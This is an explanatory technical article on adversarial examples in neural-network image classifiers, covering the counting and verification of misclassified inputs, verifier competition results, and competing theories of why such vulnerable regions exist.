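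The researchers tried the method on the whole cube of possible images but left those results out because they were too noisy. The attack can also fail far from the training data because a network's gradients there can be too close to zero. The researchers therefore report results for two smaller regions, one around the training images and the other around points on the boundary between images of different classes.

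They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. They varied dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training to reduce overfitting, and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training images was usually lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion MNIST, for example, it was lowest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy was highest at 0.3 and 0.4. Between classes, the amount of boundary generally rose with dropout.

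The pattern was less consistent for fully connected networks, so a small boundary isn't a reliable sign of accuracy on every architecture. Burfitt and colleagues describe boundary volume in convolutional networks as "inversely proportional" to accuracy, but a minimum near the best setting isn't enough to establish proportionality. They also didn't compare the volumes with robust accuracy, and a network with little total boundary could still have that boundary very close to the test images.

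## Can the misclassified set be computed or counted exactly?

For many common networks, we can in principle compute the exact set of inputs that break a stated rule, but the computation soon takes too long. The first study of the problem got exact counts only for small networks with two inputs. Researchers have answered easier questions about much larger networks, such as whether a region contains any violation.

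All of these methods need a rule that a computer can check. For a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, engineers can write rules that cover large parts of the input space, such as that the network must never call a certain type of encounter "clear of conflict". No such rule gives the true class of an image, so researchers usually check that the label stays the same for all small changes to a test image. The violation rate is the fraction of a stated input domain on which the network breaks the rule.

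### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. We call the neuron "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function plus a constant, because every neuron either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs 0. The inputs that produce this on-off pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a polygon or a cube. A linear rule about the output, such as "the logit for 7 must be higher than the logit for 1", makes one more flat cut through each polytope. The inputs that violate the rule lie on the wrong side of these cuts, so they form a union of polytopes.

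The smallest useful example has one neuron and two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose an output above 0.5 is unsafe. Where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, the neuron is off and the output is 0, which is safe. Everywhere else, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is unsafe if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.5. The unsafe set is therefore the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Its area is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, so the violation rate is 12.5%.

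This calculation needed only two pieces, but a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ, one for each on-off pattern. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 neurons and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. Far fewer can occur because the networks have only five inputs, but the 50 neurons of the first layer alone can cut the five-dimensional input space into about 2.4 million pieces, and each later layer can cut these further.

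### Is there any violation at all?

A verifier either finds an input in a stated domain that violates the rule or proves that none exists. When the verifier is used to check for adversarial examples, the domain is the set of all images that the permitted changes to an original image can produce, and an input violates the rule if a wrong class has the highest logit. If the verifier proves that there are no violations, no attack limited to those changes can succeed on that image.

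*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) builds on a proof that deciding whether any input violates a given property of a network is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published that proof in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier. You can easily check a violating input by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

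The question is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c must each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, but the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. We can build a network that computes both expressions for a whole list of conditions and variables. Finding an input for which every condition gives 1 and every variable check gives 0 then solves the puzzle. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

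### Bounding and splitting

Most current verifiers first compute a range that is guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs on the domain. If the whole range is safe, the proof is complete. If some of the range is unsafe, they split the domain and repeat the process on each piece.

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest ranges. In the example, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1 and the output between 0 and 1. This range is too wide to show whether the output exceeds 0.5. In deeper networks, the ranges are often much too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how neurons depend on each other. If one neuron computes x and another 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2.

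Linear bounds keep more of this information. If a neuron's sum z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The right side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper bound is (z + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2. The verifier combines such bounds through all the layers to get one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for the whole network.

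It can then split the domain by cutting the range of an input feature, which works well when there are few features, or by treating the case where a neuron is on separately from the case where it is off. In each case the neuron is linear, so its bounds have no error. Splitting on the single neuron in the example solves the problem at once, because the output is 0 in one case and x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the other. In a large network, thousands of neurons may need splitting, and each split can double the number of cases.

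### What verifiers could solve in 2026

An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total.

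The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and splitting on graphics cards. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Input features that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
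| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. The competition also included 100 logic puzzles written as networks, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method can be fast on every network if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, but many individual problems can be solved in practice.

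The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it sounds. There were only 18 problems, and the number of pixels allowed to change ranged from one to all of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the winner failed on 77 of their 200 problems, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer problems and left out images that a simpler method could easily verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Nobody has explained this result, and the set contains few if any known violations that could expose a false proof.

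Timeouts also limit how precisely we know a network's robust accuracy. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. For two CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255, the results were:

| Network | Proven correct | Timed out | Robust accuracy lies between |
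|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell which network is more robust. Still, attacks alone would only provide an upper bound.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition's organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Computers round numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary can violate the rule on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

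### Counting by halving

When a verifier finds an input that violates a rule, there may be no others or billions more. Marzari and colleagues therefore defined #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting all the inputs in a domain that violate the rule. Dividing the count by the number of inputs in the domain gives the violation rate.

They proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. The proof uses the same kind of encoding as above. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Counting can be much harder than finding a single solution, and a fast method for it would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

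Their exact algorithm needs only an ordinary verifier, which it runs twice on each part of the domain:

1. Look for an unsafe input. If there is none, the part is entirely safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Look for a safe input. If there is none, the part is entirely unsafe, and all of its inputs count as violations.
3. If the part contains both, cut it in half and repeat the process on each half.

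In the example, two rounds of halving divide the unit square into quarters. The output is at most 0.5 in three of them, so these are safe. The fourth runs from 0.5 to 1 in both directions, and the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 cuts it diagonally, so exactly half of it is unsafe. Dividing this quarter into four again gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two that the line cuts in half. (This ignores single points where the output is exactly 0.5, which have no area.)

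The process never ends, because no set of upright squares fits exactly against a slanted line. Each time we divide each undecided square into four, the number of undecided squares doubles and their total area halves. After ten rounds, 512 squares are undecided and we know that the unsafe area is between 0.1245 and 0.1255, which is close to 0.125 but not exact.

Marzari and colleagues therefore count inputs on a grid. With steps of 0.01, the unit square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The halving now always ends, because a part with only one point is either safe or unsafe. In the example, 1,275 grid points are unsafe, so the violation rate on the grid is 12.4988%. Without the grid, even a perfect verifier for continuous values couldn't make the halving stop at a slanted edge, and most edges between the pieces of a ReLU network are slanted. The researchers nevertheless write that a verifier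 that handles continuous values would make the grid unnecessary.

### An approximate count with a guarantee

CountingProVe, the approximate version, first tries to count the violations in the whole domain exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If that fails, it finds some violating inputs by random sampling and splits the domain at their median along one feature, so that each side should contain about half of the violations. It then keeps one side, chosen by a fair coin toss, and tries the exact count again on that side.

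After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough to count. Let v be the number of violations in it divided by the number of inputs in the whole original domain. Since each cut discarded about half of the violations, the estimate is

VR = 2^(s − β) · v

where β is a small safety margin that lowers the result slightly.

The cuts don't have to split the unsafe area equally for the estimate to be correct on average. Suppose we cut the example at x₁ = 0.8. The left side contains an unsafe area of 0.045 and the right side 0.08. We keep one side by coin toss and double its unsafe area, so the estimate is either 9% or 16%, and the average of the two is the correct 12.5%. The same holds for any cut, because each unsafe input has a probability of 1/2 of being on the side we keep. After s cuts, the probability that it remains is 1/2^s, which offsets the factor of 2^s by which we multiply the remaining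 unsafe area.

With the safety margin, the average estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A single estimate is therefore too high with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and reports the smallest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are. The probability of this is at most 2^(−βt).

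Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so βt is 7 and the lower bound is correct with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁷, or 99.2%. They get an upper bound by counting the safe inputs the same way and subtracting the result from 100%. They give the same probability for the whole interval, but since either bound can fail, the argument only guarantees about 98.4%. Poor cuts make the interval wider but not less reliable.

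Both algorithms ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card. The random networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and the exact algorithm had a time limit of 24 hours per network.

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time | CountingProVe interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 20.78% | 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| Random | 2 | 55.22% | 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
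| Random | 5 | None | Over 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 minutes |
| Random | 10 | None | Over 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | None | Over 24 hours | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | None | Over 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

The exact algorithm failed on every network with five or more inputs. CountingProVe finished on all of them, but its intervals are wide when the rate is low. On ACAS Xu 2.1, the upper bound is 11 times the lower bound.

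Plain random sampling works better for rates of this size. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 106,000 random inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence. A network with 300 neurons can process that many inputs in seconds. CountingProVe's guarantee is also probabilistic, so its four hours of computing in these tests didn't produce a stronger kind of guarantee. It might be more useful for violations so rare that sampling finds hardly any, although its cuts also rely on sampled violations.

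### Finding out which inputs are unsafe

Someone who wants to repair a network or block its unsafe inputs needs to know where those inputs are. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce an output in that set. In the example, the preimage of the outputs above 0.5 is the triangle.

The linear bounds that verifiers compute can also approximate the preimage from inside and outside. Where the lower bound exceeds 0.5, the output does too, so these inputs form an inner region that is entirely unsafe. Where the upper bound is at most 0.5, the input is safe, so the remaining inputs form an outer region that contains every unsafe input. In the example, the upper bound (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives an outer region with an area of 0.5, four times the true area. The lower bound αz gives an empty inner region if α is 0 and the exact triangle if α is 1.

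*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes a method that automatically chooses such bounds to make the inner region as large as possible, then divides the domain and computes a new polytope for each part. *PREMAP* (2024) extends this to outer regions. In the example, splitting on the neuron makes both the inner and outer regions equal to the triangle, which halving the inputs could never do.

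Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, made the method fast enough for some convolutional networks. They report that their version, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. They also tested it on patch attacks, where the attacker can change every pixel inside a small square, as a sticker on a traffic sign might. PREMAP2 finished within the time limit three times as often as PREMAP on the non-trivial cases. They say an earlier method by Kotha and colleagues (2023) computes only outer regions and works poorly on images because it splits the inputs.

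PREMAP2 guarantees that every input in the inner region has the stated output, but it estimates the region's volume by random sampling and can give a confidence interval for it. It can also weight inputs by how likely users expect them to be, so users can measure the violation rate on the inputs they expect.

A verifier can also prove that every point in a region around an adversarial example is adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers by starting with a region based on known adversarial examples and shrinking it until the proof succeeded. Such a region can contain an enormous number of images and still be a small part of the full adversarial region, especially if it is a box. In the example, the largest box that fits in the unsafe triangle is the square from 0.75 to 1, which covers half of the triangle. In the equivalent shape with ten inputs, the largest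 box covers only 0.036%.

Boxes are more practical when a network has few inputs. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a tool called ProVe to divide the input space into safe and unsafe boxes for networks that control a robot or an agent in a grid game. They trained thousands of these networks, and some had adversarial inputs concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing would probably miss them. These regions moved unpredictably during training. Even a few such inputs could make the system considerably less safe.

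### Estimating very rare violations

Random testing usually misses very rare violations, and ruling them out takes a huge number of tests. If a million random inputs all turn out to be safe, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about three in a million.

Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2019, reaches rare violations in stages. Suppose that in the example only outputs above 0.999 are unsafe. About one random point in two million is then a violation. But 12.5% of points have an output above 0.5, a quarter of those have one above 0.75, and a quarter of those have one above 0.875. Each further stage halves the remaining distance to 1 and keeps a quarter of the points. After nine such stages, the threshold is about 0.999, and the estimated violation rate is

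0.125 × (1/4)⁹ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁷

A thousand points per stage are enough for a rough estimate of each fraction. The method replaces the points that fall below the new threshold by taking small random steps from the remaining points and keeping only the steps that stay above the threshold.

This works well in the example because the output rises steadily towards the unsafe corner. If a small unsafe region has no slope leading to it, the points may all gather somewhere else, and the estimate can be far too low.

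### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it provides | Guarantee | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether any violation exists | A proof or a counterexample, if the program is correct | 138 million parameters, for selected changes to selected images |
| Exact halving | The number of violations on a grid | Exact | 2 inputs and 64 hidden neurons |
| CountingProVe | A range for the violation rate | Holds with a chosen probability | 10 inputs, or 5 inputs and 300 neurons |
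| Preimage approximation | An inner and an outer region | Certain for the regions, estimated for their volume | Some convolutional image classifiers |
| Provable adversarial region | One region around known adversarial examples | Certain for every input in the region | Image classifiers |
| Plain sampling | An estimated violation rate | Holds with a chosen probability | Any network that runs quickly, if violations aren't too rare |
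| Multilevel splitting | An estimate of a very small rate | None if the search misses a region | Any network that runs quickly |

None of these methods can compute the full set of inputs that an image classifier misclassifies. Halving the range of each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 features just once would produce 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, boxes. Splitting on neurons instead avoids some of this work, but no verifier can check whether an image is misclassified if it has no agreed correct label.

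## Why do neural networks have such regions?

No explanation is generally accepted. Szegedy and colleagues first attributed these regions to extreme non-linearity, but that explains rare pockets of wrong answers better than the large connected regions found since. Other explanations involve how networks add up evidence, overfitting, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and patterns in the data that people can't see. Several of these can be true at once, because some describe the network and others the data.

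### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n features with an average weight of size m, and an attacker moves each feature by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε · m · n. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 features, an average weight of 0.1 and a step of 8/255, this is

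3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6

A shift of 9.6 is enough to move a two-class classifier from 99% certainty in one class to 99% certainty in the other. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and the attacker instead moved each feature up or down at random, the typical shift would be only 0.17.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave linearly, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the direction of their single-step attack and found that the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network under the same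 attack.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses linearity to explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. If different networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is more nonlinear, were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

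*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) locates the exact points where a network passes from one linear piece to another. An image and its adversarial version usually lay in different pieces, and the network's output bent more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version of that assumption, in which both images share one piece. But the output can bend slightly many times and still rise at an almost constant rate, which is nearly all the explanation needs. Carlini and Wagner's finding that logits rise almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example supports this weaker version.

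### Boundaries tilted by overfitting

A different objection applies even to linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the classifier's ordinary score is also a sum over all features. If the number of features doubles and the weights and pixel values stay similar, both the attacker's effect on the score and the ordinary score double. A shift of 9.6 is large compared with ordinary scores around 5 but small compared with scores around 500.

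Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave them 51 times as many pixels. They trained a linear classifier at each size and measured the L2 length of the change needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits. The length rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

They also constructed a linear problem without any adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all the pixels on the right about equally. To reach the classifier's boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

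In their own explanation, adversarial examples appear when the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Suppose one feature, x₁, is around −1 in the first class and +1 in the second, while another, x₂, stays within a few thousandths of 0 in both. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes and is a distance of 1 from a typical input. The boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 separates them almost as well, because 100x₂ is only a few tenths, but its distance from a typical input is only 1/√(1 + 100²) ≈ 0.01. An attacker can cross it by changing x₂ slightly. The data hardly vary in that direction, so test images can't reveal the problem.

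Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. The angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test accuracy was best in between. Much smaller changes were enough to make the overfitted classifiers misclassify an image, and these changes looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks. With strong regularisation, the changes looked like faint parts of digits.

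Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that the same thing happens in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt it. Overfitted networks should make unrelated mistakes, but adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. That would explain why a network's gradients look more like parts of real images after adversarial training, but other explanations predict this too.

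### Two spheres with known answers

Several researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses an artificial problem in which every input has a known class. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

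"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million different points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

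Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the sphere. The average distance is greatest if these errors form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap containing 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator, so most points are about 0.1 from an error. At an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is still only about 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks with three architectures, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit.

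This result depends on the network making some errors. A network whose hidden neurons compute squares learned a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method for building a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The method uses the fact that in high dimensions, two random points on the same sphere are almost always √2 times its radius apart.

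The sphere experiments also show one way errors can arise. Gilmer and colleagues started a squaring network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training lowered the loss by making the network more confident on typical points, but this created errors on rare ones.

MNIST doesn't follow the sphere limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST images but lies an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the images, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. A set of errors about this size could therefore be much farther from the images. They also constructed a set along a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contained about 0.01% of the images but was only 0.084 away on average, similar to the boundaries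 Tanay and Griffin describe.

### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest one

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar geometry to the noise around a single image. Suppose that the boundary near the image is flat and that everything beyond it is an error. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects the result, and this part also has standard deviation σ. If the boundary is a distance d away, the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is

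μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is 2.33σ from the image. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of √3,072 · σ ≈ 55σ. A network can therefore classify 99% of noisy copies correctly even though a change 1/24 as long as the noise is enough to cause an error. To double the distance to the nearest error, the error rate on noisy copies would have to fall from 1% to about two in a million.

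The formula for d gives the exact distance from the original image to the nearest error only if the boundary is flat. For an error set of any other shape, −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, and the original image may be much farther from one. For example, if the errors are all the points more than 57σ from the image, about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is less than 2σ from an error, but the original is 57σ from the nearest one. Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula roughly matched the distances on real image classifiers.

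This relation means that poor performance in noise and vulnerability to attack are often the same problem, but it doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise at all.

### Theorems that cover every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. They consider inputs whose n features all lie between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of this space. Let U be the highest probability density of the true class. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

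1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The printed theorem mistakenly has 2π in the exponent, which Goradel and colleagues corrected using the proof.) If the class is spread evenly over the whole space, U is 1, and with ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%, even though two random images of CIFAR-10's size are typically 22.6 apart.

Real image classes are much more concentrated. If a class fits in a box with sides of 0.5, then U is at least 2^3072 in 3,072 dimensions. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images.

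*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the assumption about density with the assumption that a smooth function turns a list of independent Gaussian random numbers into an image. If a class covers half of the probability, at least half of its images come from lists within a distance of 0.67 of a list whose image gets another label. This is a small step, since a typical list of 100 such numbers is about 10 from the origin. Because the function is smooth, the step changes the image by a limited amount. The result is a concern only if that limit is small, since a smooth function could still turn a step of 0.67 into a visible change from a cat to a dog.

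Both theorems are about label changes, and they apply to any classifier, including a person. If their assumptions held for photographs with an invisibly small ε, a tiny change to most photographs could also make people label them differently. Attacks on networks succeed where people's answers stay the same, so these theorems can't explain the difference between networks and people.

Networks are also more vulnerable than the theorems require. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for sparse attacks guarantees that changing k of an image's n features succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2U · e^(−k²/n). Even if a class were spread evenly over all CIFAR-sized images (U = 1), k would have to be 128 to guarantee success on 99% of them. Cinà and colleagues' attack needed to change a median of 5 features on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

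### Does resolution make networks easier to fool?

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that extra dimensions alone don't make robust classification harder. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height this way also doubles each image's L2 norm. Every possible classifier is vulnerable to changes of L2 norm 2ε on the enlarged digits if and only if every possible classifier is vulnerable to changes of norm ε on the originals. These changes are the same size relative to the images, so the problem is equally hard.

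Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. With adversarial training, the change needed to fool a network grew roughly as the theorem predicts. The researchers also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost as many features. CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the complexity of the images seems to matter more than the number of features.

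Goradel and colleagues tested real photographs and AI-generated images instead of enlarged digits. They used three collections (vegetable seeds, food, and images from ten AI generators), reduced each to four resolutions, and trained 192 networks. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per feature needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of the images.

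| Images | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 times |
| AI-generated images | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 23 times |

The larger images have 39 times as many features, so the total L2 length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. To keep the change per feature constant, the length would have had to grow by a factor of 6.25, as it nearly did for Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. Higher resolution therefore made these networks easier to fool, by an amount that the linear argument alone doesn't predict.

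The inevitability theorems don't predict it either. Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each image class by drawing a box around about 30,000 examples, most of them altered copies of a smaller set. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.8n). For classes this concentrated, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only when the mean squared change exceeds about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. The volumes shrank even faster at higher resolutions. The box estimates are rough, but only an enormous error in them would change this conclusion.

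Goradel and colleagues cite a proof by Pal and colleagues (2023) that robust classification is possible only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. It is possible whenever the classes are also far enough apart, but nobody knows how to check that for photographs. Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from the geometry, the images or the networks.

Results on network traffic are similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that attacks on intrusion detectors succeeded much more often when the detectors used 123 features than when they used 12, although in some set-ups the success rate fell between 12 and 30 features before rising. The extra features also carry new information, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

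*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies geometric arguments to convolutional networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so overfitting and patterns in the data can't cause their adversarial examples. However, because they were never trained to classify correctly, their adversarial examples are only changes of label, not correct answers turned into errors.

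### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that do predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse. For two classes labelled y = −1 and y = 1, they call a function f of the input a useful feature if y · f(x) is positive on average. The feature is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the most harmful change to each input that the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

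Suppose that each of the 3,072 pixel values in a photograph is on average 0.01 higher for dogs than for cats, and that the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel barely helps to tell the two apart. But the sum of all the pixels is on average 30.7 higher for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 5.5 within each class, so a classifier that uses the sum is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers every pixel of a typical dog photograph by 0.01 gives it the sum of a typical cat photograph, and the classifier labels it a cat. The classifier hasn't overfitted, because the pattern holds for new photographs too.

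To test whether real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues made training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They used a small targeted attack on each image to make an ordinary network assign it to another class, then labelled it as that class. An altered photo of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

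| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class moved to the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most informative because there the visible content consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs in its training set would mislabel every dog in the test set. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned a pattern in the tiny changes that also occurs in real images of the target class.

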